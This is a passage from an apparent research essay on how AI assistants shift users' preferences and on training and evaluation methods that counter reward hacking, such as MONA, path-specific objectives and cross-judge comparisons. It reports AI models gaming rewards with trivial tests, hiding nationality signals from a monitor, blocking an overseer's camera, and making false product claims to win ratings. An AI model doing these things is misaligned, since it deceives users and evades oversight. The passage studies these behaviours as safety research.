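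Ammann argues that the legitimacy of a preference change depends on how it came about. In each of her three examples, someone ends up loving jazz. Daniel suspects he is missing something, goes to concerts for weeks and slowly comes to hear what his friend hears in the music. Elsa joins a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love jazz. Since the result is the same, the objection to Elsa's case must concern the process. Ammann proposes that a change is more legitimate the more the person directs it and the more easily she can slow, stop or redirect it. In the third example, Finley watches one recommended video after another and becomes obsessed. Ammann considers this case unclear because nobody coerced Finley, but Finley didn't set out to change either.

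Accounts of manipulation address the same problem by looking at the influencer. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define online manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. Robert Noggle's older account says that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of what the manipulator regards as ideal. A recommender could hardly manipulate anyone by this standard, because it presumably has no ideal for a user's beliefs. For software, it seems better to ask what it does to people and why training rewarded that behavior than to ask what it intends. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) distinguish manipulation from permissible change and stress that people also have preferences about how their preferences should change.

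Education is a hard test for these accounts. A seven-year-old doesn't decide to start loving books, can't leave the classroom and seldom notices how the teacher is changing her tastes. Yet most people want schools to shape children's values. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, point out that moral and democratic theorists have long considered institutions responsible for developing fairness, self-control and tolerance. A good school differs from Elsa's cult chiefly because it gives its pupils the knowledge and confidence to later reject what it taught them, which a cult tries to take away. A person's freedom after her values change may therefore matter more than whether she freely chose the change.

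Adults usually choose therapy and can leave it. A therapist may still steer a conversation without announcing every move, so hidden influence isn't always wrong. It seems to matter that she could explain her method to the patient without ruining its effect. But consent isn't enough. The simulated therapy users who rewarded a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs had also chosen to use it, and they liked what it told them. A therapist whose pay depended on how much patients liked each session would be under the same pressure as that chatbot.

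Accounts of which preference changes should count disagree about advertising. A standard that considered only how a preference was changed would allow a cigarette billboard, because its influence isn't hidden: everyone knows what a billboard is for, and nobody has to look at it. Many people object to it all the same, because of what cigarettes do. A standard that considered only harm would allow software to show people an advert for a harmless scarf when it detects that they are lonely and tired, even though this method is hidden and exploits a weakness.

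Joan's assistant told her that bookkeeping was a dying trade. If it would have said this only if it were true, and if the remark would still have moved her had she known that the company has hundreds of call-centre adverts to fill, then the assistant gave her a reason to change her mind, and the company's interest matters much less.

Process tests have drawbacks too. Someone can come to believe a conspiracy theory by reading freely and at her own pace, and the change would be legitimate but bad. Ammann accepts this, since she does not claim that legitimate changes are always good. Other changes are acceptable even though nobody can stop them halfway. For example, having a child changes what most parents care about, and they can't try it first.

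### Is there anything to drift from?

All the standards so far depend on Joan having had some preference, or at least on there being better and worse ways for her to form one. A more radical objection is that people largely make their values by choosing. If there was no fact about which job Joan preferred until she opened one of the adverts, the assistant can't have led her away from her preference. If V is her considered judgement, V doesn't exist until somebody has her consider the matter in a particular way.

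Kanwal and Tran cite evidence from psychology and economics for much of this. People favour a medical treatment when told its survival rate but turn against it when told the equivalent death rate. They express different preferences depending on whether researchers ask them to choose between options, rate them or price them. After a choice, they often come to value the chosen option more and the rejected one less. Kanwal and Tran conclude that asking people for their preferences influences how those preferences form.

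Schmer-Galunder (2026) makes a social version of the objection in *Culture in the Code*, arguing that values emerge through what communities do together, so nobody can extract them from an individual's behaviour. She cites the anthropologist Clifford Geertz on cockfights in Bali, where a man may bet a large part of his yearly income at even odds on the plainly weaker bird. Software given only a record of his bets would infer that he loves risk or can't judge birds. According to Geertz, he is showing loyalty and saving face, and the bet makes sense only among people who understand it that way.

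*The Specification Trap* (2025) extends the argument to words such as "honesty". Once millions of people write with AI, they face questions about authorship that did not exist when developers recorded what people meant by the word. The paper argues that retraining on new preference data won't help because people still answer in the old vocabulary. That seems too strong, since people invent new terms and revise old ones. New data would probably help once the vocabulary had changed.

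The same evidence provides part of the reply. Kanwal and Tran report that choosing changes preferences mostly when they were weak or uncertain to begin with. They also describe preferences as layered, from short-term wants to abstract values such as security and benevolence, and say the values tend to persist. Joan may have had no settled view about call centres, but she certainly wanted to pay her rent and not to be lied to. An assistant that made her indifferent to either would have changed a preference she already had.

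One can also reply that people do construct many of their preferences, but that some ways of constructing them are better than others. A jury has no verdict before it deliberates, yet a bribe still corrupts the trial. Similarly, we can object to how an assistant helped form Joan's preference without claiming that she already had a different one.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) distinguish between two kinds of preference change. Some preferences change because people learn more about the world or themselves, and an assistant can then aim at what they would want if they were informed. Others change through drift, an act of will or a transformation, and the new preferences are no more rational or informed than the old. They concede that informed preferences give no answer in those cases. Their broader proposal is to align an AI system with standards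 that suit its social role, on which the people affected would have to agree. We judge doctors and teachers by what someone in their job owes the people they serve, and we can do so without first establishing what each patient or pupil really wants. People may disagree just as much when they negotiate these standards, but the assistant can't settle the disagreement merely by changing what Joan wants.

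If the strongest form of the objection is right, the company can no longer claim that its surveys and click counts approximate a preference Joan had all along, or describe every change in her as damage. But its position as an optimiser becomes harder to defend, because when a system helps to create a preference and then satisfies it, the satisfaction is not independent evidence that anyone is better off. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues on these grounds that nobody should use engagement as the only measure of welfare for a system that adapts to its users. The more such a system can influence what people want, the more it should have to meet other requirements, including disclosure, the chance to contest and reverse a change, a person's endorsement on reflection, and measures of well-being that don't depend on the preferences in question.

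Some of these requirements resist the influence they are meant to limit better than others. Endorsement on reflection proves little if the person is locked in, as Bob may be. A way out is harder for a system to fake. If Joan can spend a month with another assistant, or with her sister, and still wants the call centre when she comes back, that counts for something even if she had no preference before she started. Some facts also don't depend on what she prefers, such as whether the rent is paid and whether what the assistant told her about bookkeeping was true.

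## Training methods that remove the reward for influencing people

A company that can't decide which of Joan's preferences should count can still try to stop rewarding its assistant for changing them. It has to find out how changes in Joan raise the assistant's reward, then redesign the training so that they don't.

### Routes from a reply to a reward

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, look for such routes with a causal influence diagram. The diagram has one node for the system's decision, one or more for the utility that training rewards, and others for anything else that matters. An arrow connects two nodes if one directly affects the other. For an assistant that can affect its rater, the main arrows are:

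reply → Joan's circumstances → rating

reply → Joan's state of mind → rating

In their terms, a system has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if it could change its reward by changing only its effect on that variable. They prove that a diagram with a single decision allows such an incentive only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision, through the variable, to a utility. Joan's state of mind lies on such a chain. If her sister's feelings don't affect the rating, they lie on no such chain, and the assistant has no incentive to hurt the sister, though it may still do so as a side effect.

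The test is easy to apply because it needs no numbers, but it can't show how strong an incentive is. The same diagram fits an assistant that gains a great deal by flattering Joan and one that gains almost nothing. The developer also has to know which arrows belong in the diagram, and a missing arrow can make a dangerous design look safe.

Everitt and colleagues use the test to redesign a recommender. The developer rewards it for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions, rather than for actual clicks. The recommender can still change those opinions, but doing so no longer increases its reward. The model has to predict what the user would click before being influenced. If the developer trains it on clicks from late in a session, it learns from people whom earlier posts have already influenced. Everitt and colleagues suggest predicting how many clicks each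 post would get if the user saw it by itself.

### Scoring outcomes as if the person had not been influenced

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turn this idea into a general training method. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm on purpose. Political beliefs are an example. For Joan's assistant, the delicate part is her state of mind, and the method works as follows:

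1. Predict how Joan's state of mind would develop under the inaction baseline, or under some other default that the developer trusts.
2. For each reply the assistant might give, predict what would happen to everything else, such as her job applications and her rent.
3. Score the result as the Joan of step 1 would score it.
4. Train the assistant to raise that score.

Joan's Sunday score rose by three points. If she would otherwise have stayed as she was, this method would credit the assistant only with the point that came from settling the rent. It resembles a version of the natural-shift rule that a developer could train on.

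Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1. The short path would give 10, but somebody is standing on it, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. An agent trained with a path-specific objective scores every plan as if the person were still standing there, so it takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the agent will use the short path, because it responds to changes in the delicate state but has no reason to cause them. In Joan's case, the assistant would notice if she changed her mind after talking to her sister, and would help her with the new plan.

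The method depends heavily on step 1. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to simulate what would happen under a trusted default policy. If that is impossible, a developer can use a simple rule for how the person usually changes, or assume that she doesn't change at all. Assuming no change may be reasonable for an evening but probably not for a year. A model of how job seekers normally change could also be wrong from the start. If the company trained it on people who already used the assistant, it might predict that Joan would come to prefer call centres even without the assistant. The assistant would then be rewarded for satisfying a preference it had helped to create.

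It is also unclear what inaction means for a chatbot, since silence is also a response to someone who has asked for help. No experiment can measure the quantity the method needs beyond a single step. Joan's mood affects how many jobs she applies for, so the developer would have to observe her in the circumstances that the assistant's work produced, but with her mood unaffected by that work. A simulation can provide this, but only if the developer trusts it.

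Even a perfect baseline removes only the reward for influence, and a system can influence people without being rewarded for it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore require the delicate state to be "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it rarely do harm. They compare a stable state to a puzzle box that opens under pressure in the right places but survives random fumbling. If the article a user finds most interesting also radicalises her, a recommender would choose it for its interest alone, and she would end up as radical as if the recommender had been rewarded for radicalising her.

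They tested the method in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, where users grow more interested in whatever the site shows them. Across 100 runs, path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' interests without appreciably reducing the accuracy of the recommendations. Much of the drift remained, and even random recommendations caused some. Krueger and colleagues' remedy, which moves recommenders between groups of users so that none benefits from its earlier influence, reduced drift at first but later increased it, because it also made the recommendations more accurate.

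Like the natural-shift rule, the method gives no credit for good influence. It would therefore remove much of the reward for tutoring or therapy, which are meant to change people.

### How far ahead a system plans

A simpler proposal is to train systems that plan only a short way ahead, as under the myopic rule. Some researchers recommend this, but others have shown that a system can gain from influencing people within a single step, and YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by separating three effects of a shorter horizon.

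A shorter planning horizon limits what a system can learn to do. If it takes twenty conversations to make Joan distrust her sister's advice, an assistant that looks only ten conversations ahead can't learn that plan in training. A shorter horizon also leaves less time for the reward gained from influencing someone to exceed the reward lost in doing it. Converting Bob, for example, is worthwhile only if the system plans at least three steps ahead. But a short horizon can also make things worse by leaving out harm that the influence causes later.

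Their example of hidden harm is clickbait, which attracts a reader now but makes her lose trust in the site later. Suppose, with invented figures, that the site shows her ten articles. While she trusts the site, she gives a clickbait article 3 and an honest one 2. After one clickbait article she becomes permanently disillusioned, and then gives clickbait 0 and honest articles 1.

| How the site chooses | What it shows | Total from the actual reader |
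|---|---|---|
| Looks one article ahead | Clickbait once, then nine honest articles | 12 |
| Plans for all ten | Nine honest articles, then clickbait | 21 |
| Scores each article as a still-trusting reader would | Clickbait ten times | 3 |

The long horizon protects the reader until the last article, when losing her trust can no longer hurt the site. The path-specific objective in the last row, which has honest articles as its default, does worst because it ignores the harm to her trust for the same reason that it would ignore any gain from manipulating her. Carroll and colleagues report that the natural-shift rule also chooses clickbait in their version of the case.

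A developer who shortens the horizon is betting that harmful influence takes time to raise the reward, and that the harm won't lower later rewards. The developer also loses useful long-term plans. An assistant trained to maximize only its next rating has no incentive to suggest a three-month bookkeeping course that Joan will find tedious for the first two months.

### Approval in advance

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to keep the short horizon without losing the long plans. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. The system maximises only the reward for its current step, but that reward includes an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later:

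reward for step i = immediate reward + approval for its expected future usefulness.

Ordinary reinforcement learning would add up all the rewards that follow. Under MONA, an assistant could get approval today for suggesting the bookkeeping course, because the overseer can see why it would help. The assistant would get nothing today for lowering Joan's expectations so that she rates it more kindly in June, unless the overseer approved of that too. Farquhar and colleagues use influence diagrams to prove that a MONA system has no incentive at one step to control later states or rewards, though it still has an incentive to manipulate the approval it gets for the current step.

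They tested MONA against ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments where a system could gain by preparing a trick in advance.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, which had to pass those tests. The overseer checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the problem. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivial tests that almost any program would pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The MONA model had a lower measured reward but wrote better programs. Joan's assistant would be in a similar position if it helped her decide in March what a good budget looks like and she judged its budgets by that standard in June.

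In the second environment, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality and then decided from the summary alone. The researchers set up the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries. It described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and with suspicion for an English one. A monitor that penalised mentions of nationality did not detect this. The MONA model decided about as well as is possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

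The third environment was a small grid where an agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole, and a camera ended the game once it detected a box going in. Agents with long horizons learned to block the camera with one box so that they could push both into the hole. The MONA agent pushed in only one box, as intended.

The two language-model environments had only two steps each, and the model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, is now several generations old. In the programming task, the researchers told the model it was a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement. The experiments show that the method can work when the trick takes two steps, but they didn't test it over months of conversation with a person.

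MONA works only if the approval doesn't depend on what actually happens. In the loan environment, the researchers also tried basing approval on what a frozen copy of the model decided after reading each summary. The hidden signals came back, because the frozen copy responded to them. The same could happen if an overseer used a prediction market to estimate how well a summary would do, since traders who spotted the signal would correctly bet on a high score.

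This rule conflicts with a natural remedy for flattery, letting people rate advice after they have seen its results. With hindsight, Joan could see that the assistant was wrong to assure her that her rent is safe, but the assistant would again be rewarded for shaping how she sees those results. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to have advice rated on foresight, before its results are known, combined with other methods for catching bad single steps. They say that MONA can't prevent sycophancy within one reply, which is how most of the flattery in deployed chatbots has appeared.

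MONA also rules out good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. MONA's developers give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it in advance. In early 2025, the developers judged this drawback too serious to justify using MONA on the systems of the time, which they considered too weak to need it.

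### Uncertainty about what someone wants

In all these methods the developer decides what the system should maximise, but in an assistance game the system has to work it out. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes this as a game in which a human and an assistant act to maximise the same reward function, whose parameters the human knows and the assistant must infer. The approach became known through a 2016 paper on "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning", and Russell made it central to *Human Compatible*. It is attractive because an assistant unsure of what Joan wants has a reason to ask her and to accept correction, since her answers help it pursue its own objective.

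Earlier studies mostly used small grid worlds with about ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* reports on an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, so the approach is no longer confined to toy problems. However, the argument for asking Joan assumes that her answers are evidence about something the assistant can't change.

Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that she wants to be a bookkeeper and a 30 per cent chance that she wants to work in a call centre. It can get 3 points by finding her a bookkeeping job if that is what she wants, or 8 by finding her a call-centre job if she wants that. A job she doesn't want earns nothing. If it asks a neutral question and she answers truthfully, it can expect

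0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 8 = 4.5.

The assistant could instead ask Joan a leading question that makes her say "call centre" regardless of what she wants. If it takes her answer at face value, it expects 8 points, so it will prefer the leading question. If it has a correct model of how she answers, it knows that she would say this either way and that it would learn nothing. Its best option would then be to guess "call centre", for an expected 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 points, so it asks the neutral question. Uncertainty protects Joan here only because the assistant knows how its own question would affect her answer.

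*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), by Stuart Armstrong and three co-authors, generalises the problem. When a system learns its reward function from a person while also maximising it, the person's feedback becomes a target for optimisation. They call a learning process "riggable" if the system can push it towards a reward function that is easier to satisfy. Only an "uninfluenceable" process makes manipulation impossible. In such a process, the reward function depends only on facts outside the system's control, so learning resembles ordinary updating on evidence.

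A person's present wishes don't meet that condition, because an assistant can change them. If a remark about dying trades makes Joan truly want the call centre, an assistant that scores itself by her current wishes will correctly predict 8 points, even though it started out uncertain about what she wanted. A developer could fix the target as what she wanted in March, which the assistant can no longer affect, but this risks locking her into that wish.

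*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) analyses a game with repeated rounds, in which the human's preferences can change and both players receive a reward that depends on the human's preference in that round. It also proves fundamental limits to learning optimal assistance in the "adaptive setting". In online learning research, that term usually covers cases where later events can depend on the learner's earlier actions, as Joan's preferences would.

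An assistance game therefore requires an accurate model of how people's words and actions reveal what they want, and some reason to think the system can't change what they want. It also takes more of the user's time, because an uncertain assistant has to ask more questions or wait to act until it knows more.

### Limits on how hard a system optimises

Another approach is to accept that the measure is imperfect and limit how far the system may pursue it. One such limit is the RLHF penalty for drifting from the starting, or reference, model. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) work out when such a penalty guarantees an improvement.

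Their definition of reward hacking assumes that a designer chooses a measure M because it seems to track the real goal V in ordinary behaviour. Let r be the correlation between M and V across what the reference system normally does. Reward hacking has occurred if optimising such a measure leaves V lower than it was under the reference system.

The argument takes only a few lines of algebra. Express M and V in standard deviations above their averages under the reference system, and call them m and v. Then

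m = r·v + √(1 − r²)·e,

where e is the part of the measure unrelated to the value, with mean 0 and variance 1. Optimisation changes how often each outcome occurs. Let D² be the average squared proportional change, weighted by how often each outcome occurred before. Statisticians call this the chi-squared divergence. The average of e can't rise by more than D, so for the averages under the new system

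v ≥ [m − √(1 − r²)·D] / r.

V is therefore certain to improve if the rise in the measure exceeds √(1 − r²) times the distance D. A weaker correlation requires a heavier penalty on distance. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), a follow-up, gives the strength of the penalty as √(1 − r²) times the standard deviation of the measure.

Standard RLHF instead uses a Kullback-Leibler penalty, which compares how likely the two systems are to take each action in a given situation. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend comparing how often the systems reach each situation, because small changes in action can lead to very different situations. For example, an assistant could add one mild sentence about Joan's sister to each reply, and after three months Joan might no longer be speaking to her sister. Their penalty achieved higher true reward than the standard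 one in RLHF and in simulated traffic control, pandemic policy and blood-glucose regulation. In some of these environments, it was hard to find a setting of the standard penalty that prevented reward hacking and still allowed much improvement.

A quantiliser, which Jessica Taylor proposed in the mid-2010s, limits optimisation more directly. It ranks the options that a trusted source might produce and picks at random from the top fraction q, whereas a maximiser would take the best. No option can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted source. If one in 10,000 of the source's replies is seriously harmful, a quantiliser with q = 10 per cent will give a harmful reply at most one time in 1,000, however well those replies score. With q = 0.1 per cent, the limit rises to one in ten.

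The formula for v also applies here. If scores are normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.9 with value, picking from the top 10 per cent raises the average score by about 1.75 standard deviations. D is then 3, and V must rise by at least half a standard deviation. Picking from the top 1 per cent raises the average score by about 2.7 standard deviations, but D is almost 10. V may still rise, but the correlation alone no longer guarantees it.

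These limits depend on the reference behaviour being acceptable. If a fifth of the reference model's replies are flattering and flattery scores well, a quantiliser with q = 10 per cent could choose only flattering replies. The developer also needs to know r, the correlation with a value that nobody can measure directly. In the effort-splitting example, M and V agreed perfectly at low effort, so r would be 1 and the formula would set the penalty to zero. The guarantee would still hold only for behaviour that the reference assistant already showed, and that behaviour did not include influence.

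When a system affects its raters, the developer must include the rater's state of mind in the situations being compared. If a penalty compares only texts, two assistants could score as almost identical while one of them was slowly changing what Joan expects. The drawback of all these limits is that they keep the system close to what it already did, so a better way of helping that is far from the reference is as hard to reach as a better way of manipulating.

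### Written principles and AI graders

Developers can also take Joan out of the scoring. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own replies to fit a list of written principles. A model then compares pairs of replies by those principles, and the developers train a reward model on its comparisons. In the original version, AI replaced people in judging harmlessness, but people still judged helpfulness.

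By 2026, such documents had become long and covered influence explicitly. Under the constitution Anthropic published in January 2026, Claude should not encourage reliance that a person wouldn't endorse on reflection. Anthropic uses the constitution to produce training data, including rankings of replies.

In an influence diagram, grading by principles replaces the route through Joan with a new one:

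reply → grader's judgement → reward

If the grader reads only the assistant's reply, changing Joan's mood or expectations does not increase the reward. But a grader that reads the whole conversation also reads her replies. If it takes her thanks as a sign of good help, it will reward whatever made her grateful, including changes to her mood or expectations.

The target is therefore now the grader's judgment, and whether that is an improvement depends on the grader's weaknesses. The grader doesn't get tired or flattered in the way Joan does, and the developer can freeze it so that training can't change it. It can also apply a principle about next month's rent when she is thinking about tonight. But it makes errors of its own, and a model can learn to exploit them in training, as happened when Williams and colleagues used a judge to filter training data. A grader can also lack the same information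 as Joan. If it sees the message that her benefits claim has gone in but not the website's error, it will approve the same lie.

The wording of the principles also matters, as the scoring guide on social harmony showed. A principle such as "respect the person's autonomy" leaves open whether to nudge Diana when she is tired. The grader has to decide, so the disagreement about which preferences should count is left to a model and whoever trained it.

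Training against a grader could also teach a system to hide what the grader penalises. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to using a weak antibiotic, which selects for resistant bacteria. Their loan experiment is weaker evidence for this than it first appears, because the model still signalled nationality through tone when they accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, rewarding mentions of nationality. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before the training, so the monitor may not have caused the concealment.

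Grading by principles works if the grader can see what matters in a reply and applies the principles as their authors intended, even to replies that training has shaped to get high grades. But it leaves out information that only Joan has. She knows whether the advice suited her and whether the letter sounded like her, while a grader has to guess. A company that wants this information has to give her reactions some weight in the reward, which gives the assistant a reason to influence them.

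## How to detect that a measure has come apart from its value

No training method described so far guarantees that Joan's rating will keep tracking her good, so the company also needs a way to notice when it has stopped. Nobody can observe V, but the company can compare the rating with another measure of V that has different weaknesses. Two measures that both track V should rise and fall together during training, so if training raises one while the other stays flat or falls, at least one has probably stopped tracking V.

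### Two measures of the same value

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise, and defines reward hacking as growth in the average bias under optimisation. The noise averages out over many replies, which leaves two measures

M₁ = V + B₁ and M₂ = V + B₂.

Over a stretch of training, the gap between them changes by

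Δ(M₁ − M₂) = ΔB₁ − ΔB₂.

A judge who always gives one point too many doesn't affect this test, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the trend. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) applies the test to models that learn from a judge with a written scoring guide. Every 20 training steps, the judge that supplies the reward and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same replies. Divergence between their score curves is the warning sign.

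V drops out of the formula too, so the gap can't show whether Joan is better off. Suppose her rating rises by 1 point and an outside judge's score rises by 0.2, so the gap grows by 0.8. This could happen because V rose by 0.2 and the bias in her rating rose by 0.8, while the judge's bias stayed the same. It could also happen if V fell by 0.5, the bias in her rating rose by 1.5 and the judge's bias rose by 0.7.

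The formula also assumes that both measures use the same units. If the outside judge's score moves by only half a point for each point of V, the gap will grow whenever the assistant really improves. It is therefore a stronger warning when one measure falls while the other rises than when both rise by different amounts.

The test fails completely if both biases grow together. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that disagreement within a panel of judges reveals the errors of individual judges but not the errors they all share. Shared errors are common among AI judges. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that combining several reward models reduced reward hacking, especially if the models had differed since their earliest training, but did not eliminate it, because all the models made similar mistakes. In *Reinforcement Learning from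 Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model learned from the combined verdict of several evaluators on mathematics problems with known answers. Its accuracy improved at first and then declined, while the evaluators' combined reward kept rising.

A second measure is more useful if it uses a different criterion as well as a different judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a training judge with three judges from other model families on medical and scientific questions. When the training judge was weak, the model made large gains that the other judges did not confirm. A stronger training judge reduced this problem, but the scoring guide left out some important kinds of failure. Judges that used the guide preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the model from before training. More judges with the same guide would not have revealed this. A second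 person who reads Joan's budget and says whether it looks helpful may share her blind spots, but a bank record avoids them by showing whether the rent went out.

### Version 12 of Meta's chatbot

Meta used this kind of comparison in a live product. *CharacterFlywheel* describes 15 versions of a model for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, which Meta built between January 2024 and April 2025. The stated goal was engagement, which Meta measured by breadth and depth. Breadth is the average share of periods in a week in which a user engaged at all. Depth is the average amount of engagement among those who did. To test a version, Meta typically gave it to 10 per cent of traffic and compared a week of results with those from another 10 per cent that had the current model.

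The developers also used reward models to compare each new version's replies with the previous version's replies to the same prompts. One reward model was trained on real users' conversations and another on conversations inside the company. A win rate of 50 per cent means that the two versions did equally well in the comparison. Successful versions usually had win rates between 50 and 65 per cent.

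For version 12, the reward model trained on user traffic gave a win rate of 70.7 per cent, while the internal reward model gave 43.7 per cent. In the live test, engagement breadth rose by only 0.05 per cent and depth fell by 2.9 per cent, whereas version 11 had raised breadth by 4.47 per cent and depth by 18.2 per cent. Meta's researchers concluded that training had pushed the model towards replies that the user-traffic reward model could not score reliably.

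They then capped these win rates at 65 per cent, with 60 per cent as the ideal, although another part of the paper gives the limit as 70 per cent. The next three versions stayed within this limit, and engagement rose again. This is weak evidence for the exact figure, which rests largely on one failure. A high win rate is also an ambiguous warning, because a much better model would win most comparisons too. The researchers also treat a wide gap between the two reward models as a warning, which is closer to the general test.

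Meta had also trained models to predict how users would react, such as whether they would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes. The researchers judged these models unfit for direct optimisation for four reasons. Users tended to leave clarifying questions unrated and to press thumbs-up as they said goodbye. Positive ratings were also more common in some activities, such as romantic role play, so a model could predict them by recognising the activity. Finally, the models relied too heavily on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier and too little on the latest reply.

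Meta still used two of these models to help rank candidate replies for the training data, so users' reactions kept some influence on what the chatbot learned.

The two reward models gave conflicting results, and the live test resolved the conflict by measuring engagement. But engagement is also only a measure, and version 12 would have passed the same test if it had kept people talking longer by making them more dependent on it. The reward models and the engagement figures can all agree while people's lives get worse, because they all measure how appealing the chatbot is.

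Meta's data also show that the comparison can mislead even about appeal. A reward model trained on data up to September 2024 predicted annotators' choices 60.8 per cent of the time in the September batch of live chats, but only 50.3 per cent of the time in the October batch, which is about chance. A frozen second judge's scores can therefore diverge from the training judge's simply because conversations have changed.

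The other problem is that a noisy check can hide a real change. When one randomly chosen annotator supplied the correct answers for a test, a trained reward model scored 59.0 per cent, no better than an untrained one. On cases where three annotators agreed, the trained model scored 70.9 per cent and the untrained one 66.8. Keeping only the unanimous cases reduces the noise, but it also removes replies that please most people and trouble a few.

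### Ratings after the consequences are known

The company can also ask the same person twice, once right after the advice and again when she knows how it turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this with 200 people in a simulated shop. Each participant had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could learn about the products only from a chatbot. The researchers had trained one version of the chatbot on immediate ratings and another on ratings given in hindsight. Participants decided whether to buy, then rated the service from 1 to 5. After buyers learned whether the product met their requirement, everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the product.

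The researchers also calculated how well each participant had really done. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored up to 1, with higher scores for prices closer to the cheapest suitable option.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
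| True result | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two chatbots differed very little in their immediate ratings but clearly in their hindsight ratings. Participants' immediate ratings were significantly correlated with their true results for the other chatbot, but not for the one trained on immediate ratings. That chatbot had learned to make the immediate rating uninformative, for instance by claiming that products had features they lacked.

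A language model played the customer and gave the training feedback, and a language model also simulated what happened after each purchase. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulation removes the reward for raising false hopes, because how a product performs in it doesn't depend on what the chatbot said. Hindsight ratings based on real results would bring back the problem that MONA's advance approval avoids, unless the company uses them only as a check and not for training.

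The shop is a favourable case for hindsight because the researchers assigned the requirement, it did not change, and whether the product met it was a matter of fact. But if the assistant has changed what Joan wants from work, her judgement when she looks back in June will reflect those changed wants. Kanwal and Tran note that whether people endorse something on reflection depends on when they are asked, since they may later judge the same events differently.

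When people are surveyed also affects which mistakes come to light. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) cites research finding that people regret their actions more in the short term, while regrets about what they didn't do build up over time. A survey one week later might catch Joan's regret about an angry message to her sister, but it would probably miss the bookkeeping course that the assistant never mentioned.

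A user may not connect a regret with the assistant. When Sharma and colleagues looked for regret in conversations with Claude, they counted it only if the user linked it to Claude's guidance. That rule avoids blaming Claude for every bad decision, but it excludes any influence the user never noticed.

### People who never used the assistant

Joan can't say what she would have wanted in May if she had never used the assistant. A company can estimate this inaction baseline for a group of people like her by randomly keeping some applicants from the assistant for a while. Suppose that after two months 30 per cent of users want call-centre work, compared with 12 per cent of the people kept from it. The assistant then accounts for a difference of about 18 percentage points. The company still can't tell from this whether the assistant changed Joan's own wishes, or whether the change in the group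 was bad, since some users may have learned what call centres pay.

An ordinary A/B test gives no such estimate. Meta's control group used the current model, so the tests compared one chatbot with another. If both had made users equally dependent, the difference in dependence would have been zero. The month-long ChatGPT trial also had no group that went without a chatbot.

In 2018, the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid a randomly chosen group of Americans to deactivate Facebook for four weeks. The group reported slightly better well-being than people who stayed on, and used Facebook less after the experiment ended. These results suggest that their earlier use was not proof of satisfaction.

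Random assignment also helps the company estimate how users would have scored their new circumstances by their earlier standards, which it can't calculate for Joan alone. The company can describe the same week in an invented person's life to both groups and ask them to rate it from 0 to 10. Survey researchers call these descriptions anchoring vignettes. If users give the week a 7 on average and the others give it a 6, the assistant has probably shifted its users' standards by about a point. The company should not count that point as an improvement in their lives. The method assumes that people judge the invented person's week by the standard they apply to their own, which may be only roughly true.

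These experiments have practical problems. People without the assistant may use a competitor's, which makes the two groups more alike. Those who find the assistant useless may stop answering surveys, which inflates the average. If the assistant helps people find jobs, keeping it from some of them for a year is hard to justify. A shorter trial would withhold it for less time but can't detect slow changes.

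People from the group without the assistant can also judge its replies, since it hasn't spent months changing what they expect of a budget. But they still have to read the reply, and a single persuasive answer fooled many of the paid judges in the study by Wen and colleagues. Neither a long relationship with the assistant nor persuasive text can influence a judge who sees only outcomes, such as whether the benefits office received the claim. But such a judge knows little about what Joan hoped for.

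### How many people a test needs

All these comparisons can miss harm to a small group, such as the 2 per cent of simulated therapy users to whom a model gave bad advice while it treated everyone else properly. If two equal groups differ on average by δ standard deviations, the number of people needed in each is about

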